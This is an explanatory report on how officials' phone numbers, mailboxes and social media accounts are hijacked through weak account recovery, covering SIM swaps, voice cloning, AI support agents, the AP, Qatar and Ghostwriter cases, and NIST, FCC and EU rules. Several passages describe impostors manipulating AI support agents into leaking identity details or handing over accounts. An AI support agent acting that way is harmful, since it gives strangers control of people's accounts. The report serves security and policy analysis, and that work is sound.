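AT&T's AI agents can remember up to 60 days of a customer's history across the website, shops and phone calls, including which phone the customer was looking at and whether the customer qualifies for a military discount. This saves callers from repeating themselves. But if an agent mentioned any of these details before checking who was calling, an impostor could use them to sound convincing in the next call. In the 2019 Princeton test, AT&T's support workers accepted knowledge of a recent payment as proof of identity.

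AT&T has also introduced a feature that might help a victim notice an impostor. *Building Trust Through Transparency in Customer Care* (Swink, 2026) describes AI-written summaries of calls with support workers, which AT&T texts to customers who have proved their identity and opted in. A customer who received a summary of a call she never made would know that someone had impersonated her. The warning would be much less useful after a SIM swap, because the text might go to the impostor.

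### From a phone number to an official account

Suppose a mayor protects her city's social media account with a strong password and a security key. The account's recovery address is her personal email, and her email provider lets users reset their email passwords with a code sent by text.

An impostor who persuades the phone company to replace her SIM card can ask the mailbox provider for that code. The impostor then searches her mailbox to see which services she uses and asks the social media company for a reset link. If the company still requires her security key after a reset, the impostor cannot get in unless it also lets someone who has lost the key recover the account by email. The impostor can also delete the warning messages before she reads them.

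The minimum rule from Büttner and Gruschka's work on account recovery extends to this chain. If each route below can succeed on its own, then

number = min(shop, call centre, app, AI agent)

mailbox = min(sign-in, number)

official account = min(sign-in, mailbox)

If the AI agent has a low rating, the official account therefore has one too, even though the mayor uses a security key. Adding an AI agent to a phone company's existing services can only lower the number's rating or leave it unchanged. Replacing a badly run call centre with a well-protected agent could raise the rating, but only if the shops and the app are at least as well protected.

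The mailbox provider might still stop the impostor. Google, for example, checks the device and location behind a recovery request and sometimes delays it. But the phone company can't easily judge the danger, because it doesn't know which accounts rely on the number, and even the owner may not remember them all.

When intruders took over the SEC's X account, X sent the reset code straight to the stolen phone number, so they did not need access to an email account. According to Verizon's *SIM Swapping*, however, criminals have often broken into a victim's email before changing the SIM card, which lets them intercept the phone company's messages. They usually want the number to receive one-time codes from banks and other financial companies. If an official's phone number and email account can each be used to recover the other, the official could lose both after a mistake by either the phone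 company or the email provider.

Verizon tells customers to call immediately if they are notified of a SIM change they did not request. Outside business hours, they have to sign in to a chat and ask the automated assistant for a person. A victim whose email the intruder controls might have trouble signing in, which would give the intruder the whole night to work through the victim's accounts.

### Locks on a phone number

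Verizon's Number Lock setting guards against port-out fraud. According to Verizon's *Unauthorized Port Outs*, a locked line cannot move to another phone company until someone turns the lock off. A second setting, SIM Protection, can block changes at Verizon itself. Both are authorization checks, because Verizon's software enforces them however convincing the caller is.

These locks protect only customers who turn them on. Both are off by default on business accounts, according to Verizon's *Mobile Security Management*. Only an account's primary contact and administrators can manage them, although other users can request a change, according to another version of the page. A public body with this kind of account would depend on its administrators to turn the locks on and to refuse an impostor who asked to remove them. If an AI support agent could remove a lock for a caller, the lock's protection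 would depend on how well the agent checked the caller's identity.

Switching phone companies has also become easier. In *Big T-Life Changes Just Landed*, Chaudhary (2026) announced a guided process for AT&T and Verizon customers who want to join T-Mobile. The median checkout takes 15 minutes, though activation can take longer. This helps honest customers, but the old company may have less time to notice a fraudulent transfer.

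The same update let T-Mobile customers change their phone number in the app, which used to require a call or a visit to a shop. T-Mobile did not describe this as a job for its AI assistant. An intruder who got into the app could change an official's number to cut them off from reset codes, but would not receive the codes, which would still go to the old number. Phone companies eventually give disused numbers to new customers, so if the official has left the old number on a dormant account, the number's next holder could receive that account's reset code.

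### What a bank's AI agent could give away

A bank's support agent might be able to replace a payment card or change the phone number on file. Sending a new card to the existing address would be fairly safe unless the impostor could also change that address. Changing the phone number is riskier because the bank would then send its codes to the impostor, which is the same weakness as Instagram's.

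For public officials, a bank is probably a less important route into other accounts than a phone company. Few social media services would accept a bank's confirmation that someone owns an account. Stolen bank records could still help an impostor elsewhere, because they contain addresses and recent payments that other companies may ask about.

*VAmoS Bench* provides the best evidence on how a bank's phone agent might behave. In it, AI agents on a fictional bank's card-services line often revealed which identity detail was wrong. A real bank might avoid that leak by having separate software compare the details, as in the follow-up test.

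### Voices as proof of identity

Some banks have let customers prove their identity by speaking. Software turns a sample of the customer's voice into a numerical description called a voiceprint. On a later call, the software scores how similar the caller's voice is to the voiceprint and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

The bank has to choose that threshold. A strict setting will reject some customers who have colds or call from noisy streets, while a looser one lets in more strangers who sound similar. Neither setting solves the problem of a cloned voice, which an impostor makes to resemble the customer's. Some systems ask for a fixed phrase, but a cloning program can produce the phrase from recordings of the customer saying other things.

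Officials are unusually exposed to voice cloning because recordings of their speeches, interviews and meetings are public. The FBI's warnings about cloned voices of senior US officials concern messages meant to fool people, so they don't show how often a clone would pass a bank's voice check. Banks can also use software that looks for signs of synthetic speech, but it has less to analyze on a phone call because the connection removes some of the sound.

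The harm a voice clone can do depends on what else the bank requires. If a matching voice can replace the PIN, the clone alone is enough, and the customer can't change their voice as they could a stolen PIN. If the bank also sends a code to the customer's phone, the impostor needs to take over the phone number too, which a SIM swap would do.

A voice clone would not help an attacker fool an AI support agent that ignored the caller's voice and relied on other proof. It might help more with a human support worker, who would be suspicious if a caller claiming to be a 70-year-old senator sounded like a teenager.

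### How anyone would find out

The Instagram flaw became public through hackers' videos, defaced accounts and Meta's letters to state officials. A mistake by a phone company's AI agent could be harder to identify. The victim's phone would lose service, but the victim would not know whether a person or a program had approved the change that caused it. Checking the company's records should show which it was.

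SIM-swapping complaints to the FBI did not rise between 2024 and 2025, though they probably would have if AI agents had been giving thieves control of customers' phone numbers on a large scale. But the figures leave out unreported thefts and end before T-Mobile said that AI was answering half its service calls, so they are not conclusive.

The scale of automated service also makes impostors hard to spot. At 200,000 conversations a day, T-Mobile's AI systems would hold about 73 million a year. Even if all 971 SIM-swapping complaints the FBI counted in 2025 had come from those conversations, that would be about one in every 75,000. A fraud detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, compared with fewer than three complaints.

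Counting failed attempts and unreported thefts would raise the number of impostors, but honest customers would still greatly outnumber them. A phone company could reduce false alarms by concentrating its checks on requests to change a SIM card or lift a lock, which are probably a small share of its calls.

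## What can be done with a hijacked official account?

An intruder who takes over an official account can publish false announcements, read private messages, approach the official's contacts, sell the account, or demand payment for its return. Someone with a lookalike account can try some of this, but starts without followers, past posts or private information. The people who put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's Instagram account in 2026 had all three and made little use of them. Other intruders have moved share prices and embarrassed a government, and one break-in at a state news agency helped set off a diplomatic crisis in the Gulf.

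### False announcements

A post from a hijacked official account reaches everyone who follows it, and readers who check the username will see the correct one. A lookalike account has to attract readers first, and careful readers may notice that it is fake.

The best-measured case involves a news agency rather than a public body. On 23 April 2013 someone took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, and posted at 1:07 p.m. that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) mentions phishing attempts on the AP's corporate network before the takeover.

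After hackers used AP's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, share prices fell for about three minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped 143.5 points, just under 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value, according to the Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). By 1:45 p.m. the Dow was up for the day again, according to WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

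The $136.5 billion was a brief fall in market value, and investors who kept their shares lost nothing. Those who sold during the dip lost money to whoever bought from them. The AP and Twitter reacted quickly, but prices had probably hit bottom before most traders heard the correction.

### The Qatar News Agency

At 11:45 p.m. on 23 May 2017, a hacker posted a story on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency with invented quotes in which the country's ruler, Emir Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appeared to criticise Donald Trump and praise Iran. The attack also hit the agency's Twitter account, according to *Qatar begins probe after state news agency hacked* (Harding, 2017).

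Qatar Tribune gives Qatar's account of how the hacker prepared. The hacker got into the poorly protected website on 19 April and entered the agency's internal network about three days later. A few days after that, the hacker controlled the whole network and had begun collecting email addresses, passwords and messages. Those passwords may explain how the false quotes also reached Twitter.

Qatar immediately announced that someone had hacked the agency. Saudi and Emirati media carried the quotes anyway and cast doubt on the denial (The New Arab, *FBI aiding Qatar in 'fake news' hacking probe*, 2017). On 5 June, thirteen days after the false story, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

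Who hacked the Qatari website is still in dispute. CNN reported in June 2017 that US investigators suspected Russian hackers, according to Snopes (2017). A month later, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed the UAE, which denied involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017) also lists the UAE as the suspected sponsor.

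It is also hard to tell how much the hack contributed to the break. *Robots and Russians* (2017), on the blog al-bab, calls the false story the "spark" for the media attacks that grew into the crisis. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotes a "pretext", which implies that Qatar's neighbours were looking for a reason to act. If the Washington Post was right, one of the four governments knew that the quotes were false because it had arranged them. The case is therefore weak evidence that a hijacked account can deceive a government, but better evidence that a prompt denial achieves little when powerful people would rather believe the fake. A lookalike website would have been less useful to them, because Qatar could have pointed to the real one.

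### Polish politicians and the Ghostwriter campaign

Ghostwriter is the security industry's name for an influence operation, an organised effort to shape the beliefs of the public or decision-makers through deception. It has mainly targeted Lithuania, Latvia and Poland with messages hostile to NATO's presence there. Its operators at first relied on hacked news websites, forged emails and invented authors. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter Update* describes five operations between October 2020 and January 2021 in which they posted from the real accounts of Polish officials, mostly from the governing coalition.

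| Date | Account | What the intruders posted |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2020 | Joanna Borowiak, member of parliament (Twitter) | Insults against abortion-rights activists |
| 19 November 2020 | Marcin Duszek, member of parliament (Facebook) | Compromising pictures of a woman, with a boast that she was his new secretary |
| 15 December 2020 | Marlena Maląg, minister for family and social policy (Facebook) | Racial slurs against women protesting over abortion law |
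| 12 January 2021 | Iwona Michałek, deputy minister (Twitter) | A false break with the governing party, and a cartoon of its leader in prison |
| 18 January 2021 | Marek Suski, member of parliament (Twitter) | Compromising photographs that appeared to show a local politician |

Poland was in the middle of a bitter argument over abortion, so an insult to the protesters from a conservative politician was believable. The same post would have been easy to disown if it had come from a lookalike account.

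Mandiant found no sign that the intruders had broken into the social media platforms. It believes they got the passwords through the politicians' email accounts. The intruders did not always lose access quickly. Three days before the insults, they had used Borowiak's Twitter account to spread a false story that NATO was preparing for war with Russia. She said she was locked out throughout that time.

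Many people did not believe the politicians whose accounts had been hijacked. *The Ghostwriter Campaign as a Multi-Vector Information Operation* (Cardiff University, 2023) quotes Anna Gielewska, a Polish investigative journalist, as saying that at first "literally, no one treated it seriously". People thought the politicians were drunk, or that any hacking was a joke. A politician who has lost an account has to persuade the public that someone else wrote the posts, but that explanation sounds like the excuse of a politician who regrets a post.

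### Reading private messages

A lookalike account has no old correspondence in it. An intruder in the real account may find years of it.

In June 2021 it emerged that hackers had got into the private mailbox of Michał Dworczyk, the head of the Polish prime minister's office, who had used it for sensitive business. A Telegram channel published material from the hacks, including details of arms purchases and the government's response to the coronavirus, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian-backed hackers target Polish government officials in hack-and-leak operation*. The intruders advertised the channel with a false post from the hijacked account of Dworczyk's wife. An EU official told the Cardiff researchers that the leak had been "very embarrassing for the government". Unlike the insulting posts, the leak gave Polish newspapers and the opposition material to discuss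 at length, and recovering the mailbox could not undo the leak.

The number of victims is uncertain. Poland's security services linked the hackers to more than 4,350 accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy calls these accounts compromised, but the Cardiff researchers call them targeted, which could include many people whose accounts were never compromised.

The group is still active. *UNC1151/Ghostwriter phishing campaign targeting Gmail accounts* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes emails that imitate Gmail security alerts and link to a copy of the sign-in page. The page collects the password and then the second-factor code, whether it came by text or from an authenticator app. Once in an account, the intruders look for sensitive documents, contact lists and linked social media accounts. They also target the relatives of public figures, who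 are less likely to have had security training.

American officials have had private accounts hacked too. Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker's encrypted messaging account hacked by Russia* (2026) reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, told Politico in June 2026 that operatives linked to the Russian government had broken into his Signal account four or five months earlier. The public learned of the break-in because he chose to talk about it.

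### Approaching the official's contacts

An intruder can write to an official's colleagues from the account the official already uses to talk to them, and can read earlier messages to copy the official's tone and continue an unfinished conversation. An impostor who hasn't taken over the account has to explain why they are writing from a new one.

In mid-June 2025, someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice messages and probably wanted access to information or accounts.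 An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

Earlier that year, elected officials and business executives received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, which would explain how the messages reached the right people. But the calls did not come from her number, a clue that would have been missing if the impostor had controlled her number or her messaging account.

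According to the FBI, impostors of this kind offer bait such as a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board, then request a copy of a passport, a money transfer or an introduction to somebody else. The FBI says some also ask for a code that copies the victim's contact list to the impostor's device, which gives them new people to target. A lookalike account can therefore collect some of what a takeover would have provided, one victim at a time. The FBI also warned in May 2025 that intruders who get into an official's account could use its contact information to target other officials.

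The FBI gave no count of victims in either of its 2025 warnings, so they don't show how often a cloned voice works on its own. Its main advice is to find the supposed sender's number independently and call it. This works against lookalike accounts and cloned voices, and also against a hijacked messaging account unless the intruder has also taken over the phone number.

### Sale and extortion

A stolen account can be worth a lot to a buyer, while a lookalike is worth almost nothing because anyone can make one for free. The value usually comes from the username, as in the Instagram thefts, rather than from the owner's office. An account in a senator's full name would be harder to sell, since few buyers could use it and the platform would probably return it to the senator.

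Intruders can earn money faster by advertising to the official's followers, which takes only minutes. They lose nothing when the platform later restores the account.

Extortion looks like a greater danger for officials than for most people, because a candidate who loses an account a week before an election may be desperate to get it back, and an intruder can threaten to publish private messages. No official seems to have publicly reported a ransom demand for a social media account, though some may have paid and said nothing. In Poland the intruders published compromising pictures, and there were no reports that they had asked for money first, which fits a political operation.

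### The 2026 elections and the French campaign

On 21 July 2026, nine months before France's presidential election, an intruder used the X account of Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, to promote a cryptocurrency for a few minutes. Two days later, someone took over the account of her party, the Rassemblement National, changed its name, picture and description, and used it to post adverts for paid software. LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) adds that somebody had also altered the party's website, replacing Le Pen's head with a cat in the colours of the Algerian and Moroccan flags. Jean-Philippe Tanguy, a party MP, called the hacking "quite serious" and said its purpose was unclear.

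Both X takeovers look like ordinary commercial fraud, and neither seems to have affected the campaign. But a political saboteur would have wanted the same access. French law bans campaigning from the day before a vote, so a candidate could find it awkward to answer a false post that appeared then.

X disrupted an attempted password-recovery attack on hundreds of thousands of users about two months before the November midterm elections in the United States, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Cyberattack targets hundreds of thousands of X users, DOJ investigates*. Attorney General Todd Blanche blamed "sophisticated cyber criminals" but did not explain how the attack worked or whether it targeted any candidates.

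The election deceptions that got public attention did not require taking over an account. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026) describes videos that used real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. Blocking one account does not stop such videos.

Platforms' efforts against impostors can also hurt the real official. X suspended the campaign account of Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska on the Friday before the vote under its rules against inauthentic accounts, and had restored it by Saturday afternoon. Another Dan Sullivan was on the same ballot. X has not explained its decision (Marsden, 2026, *Dan Sullivan's X account suspended after being flagged as potentially fake*). The senator lost his account for about as long as many hijacking victims do, though no intruder is known to have been involved.

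### How much harm follows

A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics. Most known intruders in official accounts wanted money, and they lost access within minutes or hours. The 2020 Twitter intruders collected only about $118,000 despite reaching an audience of millions.

Political fakes have often done no better. The Cardiff researchers cite an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that found almost no engagement with Facebook posts about an invented radioactive leak in Lithuania. The former editor of a Lithuanian news site told them that about 200 people read a false story hackers hid there in 2018, and nobody shared it on Facebook. The 2018 story was not sent to a politician's followers, but Gielewska said hackers also spread the leak story from the hijacked Twitter accounts of an expert and government officials. The Atlantic Council's finding covers only Facebook.

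The Cardiff researchers think that likes and shares are the wrong measure of Ghostwriter's effect, because it may have had a "significant cumulative impact" over several years. That is plausible, since repeated small scandals could wear down trust in a government. But their evidence comes from nine interviews and published reports on 34 incidents, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Measuring that would have required surveys from before and after the posts, which don't seem to exist.

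The opposing argument is that a false post can do harm before anyone corrects it. In 2013 one moved the American stock market in three minutes, and restoring the account did not help people who had already sold. Prices can recover, but people who flee a city after a false evacuation order may be hurt on the road before they learn it was false. A false post is most dangerous when readers must act at once, already half expect the news and have no quick way to check it. Traders were waiting for the SEC's Bitcoin decision in 2024, which made the false announcement of its approval easy to believe. During a military standoff, a false announcement from a defence minister's account could meet all three conditions.

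No hijacked official account seems to have caused a death or a military clash so far. This is some reassurance, but the record is short. If a disaster has the same chance p of following each hijacking, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)^n

which falls below 5% only when p is larger than about 3/n. A hundred harmless hijackings would therefore still be compatible with a disaster in about one case in thirty. The calculation treats all hijackings as alike, which they aren't. Most happen on quiet days and promote something for sale, so they reveal little about what would happen if an intruder struck in the middle of a crisis.

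The sceptics' argument also applies mainly to posts, which people notice and platforms delete. Bacon's account and Dworczyk's mailbox held private correspondence, where the damage depends on what the intruder read and how long the intrusion went undetected. Because such intruders try not to be noticed, these intrusions are probably underrepresented among the known cases.

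## What do regulators expect of account recovery?

Meta's support tool sent Instagram reset links to strangers without checking that the address they gave was the one on the account. Rules for phone companies in the United States and banks in the European Union would make this kind of reset hard to carry out lawfully. Social media companies have only general duties to protect accounts, which regulators usually enforce after something has gone wrong. The rule closest to the missing check is in a US government standard that Meta does not have to follow.

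### The US federal standard

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* apply to federal agencies' online services, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. The SEC must therefore follow them for its own sign-in page, but X does not have to follow them when it protects the SEC's account. NIST's *Change Log* for the 2025 edition lists revised requirements for account recovery and notices to account owners.

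NIST recognises four ways to recover an account. The owner can use a code saved in advance, use a code sent to a registered address, use a code sent to a trusted contact, or repeat the identity check from when the account was opened. The proof required depends on how strongly the account is protected, which NIST ranks in three "authenticator assurance levels".

| Level | Protection at sign-in | What the owner needs for recovery |
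|---|---|---|
| 1 | One proof, such as a password | One code, from any of the three sources |
| 2 | Two different proofs | Two codes from different sources, or one code plus a proof the owner still has, or a repeated identity check |
| 3 | Two proofs, including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device | The same as level 2, but a biometric match if the owner first proved their identity in person at the highest standard |

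Suppose the city councillor protects her account with a password and a security key, and loses the key. At level 2 she would need her password and one code to recover the account. If she had also forgotten the password, she would need two codes from different sources, such as her mailbox and a sheet she had printed. An intruder who had broken into her mailbox would have only one of these codes and would fail. This requirement largely deals with the weakness that Büttner and Gruschka measured, in which a poorly protected mailbox cancels out the protection of a security key.

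The service must also notify the owner at every email address, phone number and app it has stored for notices, and must let each owner store at least two of these. If the only one stored is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. An intruder who controls an official's email account could delete the email but would have a harder time stopping the letter.

Meta's reset would have broken these rules. NIST allows a service to send a code to a "claimant-chosen address", but the claimant can choose only among addresses the owner has already registered. To register a new address, the service must send a confirmation code there and have the owner enter it. The intruder in the hackers' video did enter such a code, but this step protects the owner only if the service has already established who is asking.

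NIST lets a service offer another recovery method, "e.g., interaction with a CSP agent", if it bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that manages people's sign-in details. The "agent" is most naturally an employee, but NIST does not rule out a program. The requirements for each level cover only codes, contacts, remaining proofs and repeated identity checks, so the better reading seems to be that an agent may guide a customer through recovery but not replace the proof. A company could instead read the clause as permission to let an AI support agent decide who owns an account, but the requirements for each level would then mean little.

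A separate part of the guidelines covers AI in identity systems. Organisations have to document their use of AI, tell those who rely on the system about it, and assess the risks with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and managing problems with AI. These steps might have led Meta's staff to ask what the assistant could do to an account, but they don't limit what it may change.

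### Phone companies

The FCC has long had rules on how phone companies identify customers, set out in *Privacy of Customer Information* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. When setting up a customer's password, a phone company may not verify the customer's identity using account details or "readily available biographical information", such as a date of birth, a home address or a mother's maiden name. It must tell the customer immediately when someone changes the password, the backup way of proving identity or the address on file, and it must not send that notice to the new contact details.

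The FCC also defines an "address of record" as one that the company has linked to the account for at least 30 days. When a caller has no password, the company may disclose call records only by sending them to that address or by phoning the customer's own number. If Instagram had followed the same definition, it could not have sent a reset link to an email address that a stranger had typed in a minute earlier.

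These older rules protect information about customers' calls but do little against SIM swaps, because the phone company can send notice of an account change by text or voicemail to the stolen number. It can also send the notice by post, but a letter arrives days too late.

In November 2023, the FCC adopted an order meant to close this gap. According to the Federal Register summary (2023), phone companies must notify customers immediately of any request to change a SIM card or move a number to another company. *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), a guide by the law firm HWG, adds that companies must have a procedure for failed identity checks, offer an account lock, train employees and keep records. The rules cover prepaid customers, whose accounts the Princeton researchers had found easy to take over, and companies that resell another network's service.

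The order also bans the questions that let the Princeton callers through. Before changing a SIM card, a phone company may not rely on biographical details, account information, recent payments or recent calls. Companies must review their methods at least once a year, and must prevent employees who take calls from seeing protected customer information until the caller has passed a check.

None of these rules is binding yet. Some provisions were due to take effect in January 2024. The FCC delayed others indefinitely because they involve collecting information, which the White House budget office must first approve under the Paperwork Reduction Act. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports that three industry associations then asked for more time, and that the FCC suspended all the rules on 5 July 2024, three days before a compliance deadline. The suspension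 was to last until the budget office finished its review, and it included rules that did not need the office's approval.

In June 2026 the regulations still exempted phone companies from the SIM-change rules until the FCC set a compliance date. It does not seem to have set one since. Three years after the FCC adopted a ban on weak identity questions, phone companies can still use them for SIM changes without violating the ban. The companies may have improved their checks anyway, but customers cannot cite a rule that requires it.

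The FCC wrote the new rules with human staff in mind. The limit on seeing customer information and the training on recognising fraud both apply to "employees". An AI support agent is not an employee, so T-Mobile could argue that the limit does not cover the systems that now answer half of its service calls. The main duty does cover them, because the company must use secure methods before any SIM change, whoever or whatever takes the request. The FCC could easily extend the limit on customer information to software, and the leaks by AI phone agents in *VAmoS Bench* are a reason to do so.

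The rules may protect public bodies less than they appear to, because a phone company can agree on different identity checks with a business customer that has a dedicated account representative and a contract covering the protection of its data. This exemption applies to both the older rules and the suspended ones. A government department with such a contract would have to read it to find out how the company checks someone who asks for account changes.

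### Banks

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate, issued guidance on authentication in 2021. It tells banks to use multi-factor authentication, or controls of similar strength, where a risk assessment shows that single-factor authentication is not enough. It also covers call centres and IT help desks, because criminals impersonate customers and staff there to get passwords reset. The guidance is not legally binding, but bank examiners can ask how a bank has dealt with the risks it describes. An AI support agent that answers a bank's phone line does the same job as a call centre, so a bank would struggle to argue that the guidance does not cover it.

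A binding US rule on payment cards addresses almost the same trick as the one used on Instagram. For at least 30 days after receiving a change of address, a card company that gets a request for an additional or replacement card may not send it to the new address until it has notified the customer at the old address or by another agreed method, or used its own procedures to confirm that the change is genuine. Regulators introduced the rule in 2007 because thieves were redirecting other people's cards. It does not cover a change of phone number, although a bank that sends sign-in codes to a new number takes a similar risk.

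New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the 2020 Twitter takeovers, has stricter rules for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. Since 1 November 2025 most of them have had to use multi-factor authentication for anyone accessing their information systems, unless the company's security chief approves equally secure controls in writing. In an October 2024 letter on AI threats, the department advised companies to avoid using text messages, voice and video as proof of identity because criminals can fake or intercept them. It said the letter imposed no new requirements, so a New York bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof is going against advice but not necessarily breaking a rule.

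The EU regulates recovery at its banks more directly. Under the second Payment Services Directive, customers generally need "strong customer authentication" to access a payment account online or make an electronic payment. This requires two independent proofs of different kinds, which can be something the customer knows, something the customer has, or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. Under the directive's technical standards, a bank that renews a customer's credentials must follow the procedures it used to issue them, and it must use strong authentication if it links a new device to the customer remotely.

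Under these rules, a bank cannot lawfully let a stranger with only a username and a new email address take over a payment account. Honest customers who have lost both their phone and their password also can't complete strong authentication, so the bank has to send them to a branch, check their identity again or post them something. A social media company with no branches and billions of users would find this harder, though it could reserve the slower process for accounts whose loss would do the most damage.

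The EU is replacing the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. It would require banks to refund customers deceived by criminals posing as the bank, and would entitle customers to human support as well as a chatbot. Banks will have a transition period before the regulation applies, so the directive still governs recovery in December 2026.

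### American law on platforms

State attorneys general warned Meta about account takeovers two years before the Instagram breach. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) quotes their letter, which described a "dramatic and persistent spike in complaints". Thieves charged thousands of dollars to credit cards stored on stolen accounts and posed as the owners to ask friends for money. So many victims turned to the states for help that the attorneys general wrote, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company."

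The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Moody Leads AGs Calling on Meta to Protect Users’ Accounts* describes a letter urging Meta to hire more staff to handle complaints, invest more in preventing takeovers, offer users better protection such as multi-step authentication, and act more firmly against scammers. It lists 40 signatories instead of 41. Nebraska's attorney general signed the letter and in June 2026 received Meta's explanation of how its support tool had given accounts away.

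An AI support agent is one way to answer more complaints without hiring as many people, but there is no public evidence that the letter led Meta to build one. The letter has no legal force, though the attorneys general called proper investment "mandatory" and could sue under their states' consumer protection laws. They did not specify how Meta should check who owns an account.

The FTC can act against any company whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A deception case would need a misleading promise about security. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that the practice caused substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. Meta could argue that users might have avoided the harm by turning on two-factor authentication, which apparently stopped the intruders. The stronger argument is that users had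 no reason to expect Instagram to send a reset link for their account to someone else's email address.

Meta is also bound by an FTC order that followed a $5 billion privacy settlement. The order took effect in 2020, lasts 20 years and covers Instagram. It requires Meta to run a security programme, undergo regular outside assessments, and review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. A tool that lets locked-out people back into private accounts seems to need such a review. If Meta skipped it or did it carelessly, the FTC could seek civil penalties, which it usually cannot do for a first offence under its general powers. But the order lets Meta decide which checks a recovery tool needs, and a diligent review might still have missed the bug. The FTC's earlier order against Twitter did not prevent the account takeovers there in 2020.

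Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain breaches of their data. Maine's deadline is 30 days after discovery. Meta dated its message to users 12 days after it found the flaw but told Maine that it notified them a week after that date, so it met the deadline either way. The public knows about the 20,225 accounts because of these laws. However, they apply after a breach, and the notices go to account owners and state officials, not to followers who may have read a false post on an official's account.

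Some states, including Nebraska, go further and require companies to protect personal information with reasonable security. A court would probably find it unreasonable to send a password-reset link to an address nobody had checked, but Nebraska's law does not list which checks a company must make.

### European law on platforms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to provide security appropriate to the risk and to build data protection into their products from the start. These requirements are broad enough to cover Meta's mistake if any of the accounts belonged to people in the EU, which is likely if most victims lived outside the United States. A company must normally tell its regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must tell users without undue delay if the risk to them is high. For a flaw discovered on 31 May, the 72 hours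 would have run out on 3 June. Companies' notices to data protection regulators are not normally public, so it is unclear whether Meta met the deadline. Its message to users, dated 12 June, would be harder to defend as prompt notice to users whose private messages a stranger could read.

An earlier case shows that the GDPR can apply to this kind of bug. In 2018 attackers exploited a flaw in Facebook's "View As" feature, which showed users how their profile looked to others. The feature interacted badly with a video uploader and produced digital keys to other people's accounts. The breach affected about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €251 million, most of it for failing to build data protection into the design. Meta said it would appeal. The fine came six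 years after the breach and did not rest on any specific rule about digital keys.

The Data Protection Commission also discusses new AI products with companies before the products reach the European market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this process as voluntary, separate from its formal inquiries, and aimed at finding serious risks. It calls the GDPR a "principled piece of legislation" that lets organisations devise their own procedures. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that the commission reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and expects more cases involving AI agents.

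Those reviews have concentrated on other matters, such as transparency, which came up in 72% of the commission's decisions. The commission's detailed observations on AI have headings on subjects such as the legal basis for using people's data, children and automated decisions, but none on security. A company could therefore discuss an AI support agent with the regulator at length without being asked how the agent decides that a customer owns an account. Nobody outside the two organisations seems to know whether Meta and the commission discussed the support assistant.

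The EU's NIS2 directive sets security duties for important industries, and a regulation of October 2024 gives the details for social networks, search engines and other digital services. These companies must manage passwords and similar secrets through a process that keeps them confidential, and match the strength of authentication to the sensitivity of what it protects. Sending a reset link to the wrong person looks like a failure of that process. But the requirements seem to be mostly about staff and suppliers who use a company's own systems, and Meta could argue that they don't cover ordinary Instagram users. Much of NIS2's enforcement also depends on national law, and Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for passing its own.

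Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required online services in the EU to give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. Several people who lost Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they could not reach a human. If any of them were in the EU, Meta may have broken this rule. However, a company could comply by employing people who answer messages but cannot restore accounts. Clorox's case against its help-desk contractor also suggests that human staff do not necessarily check identity better.

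The same law requires the largest platforms, including Instagram, to assess risks to elections and public security, and to do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A tool that can reset a politician's password might be such a feature, though a company could easily overlook it because customer support does not look like an election issue.

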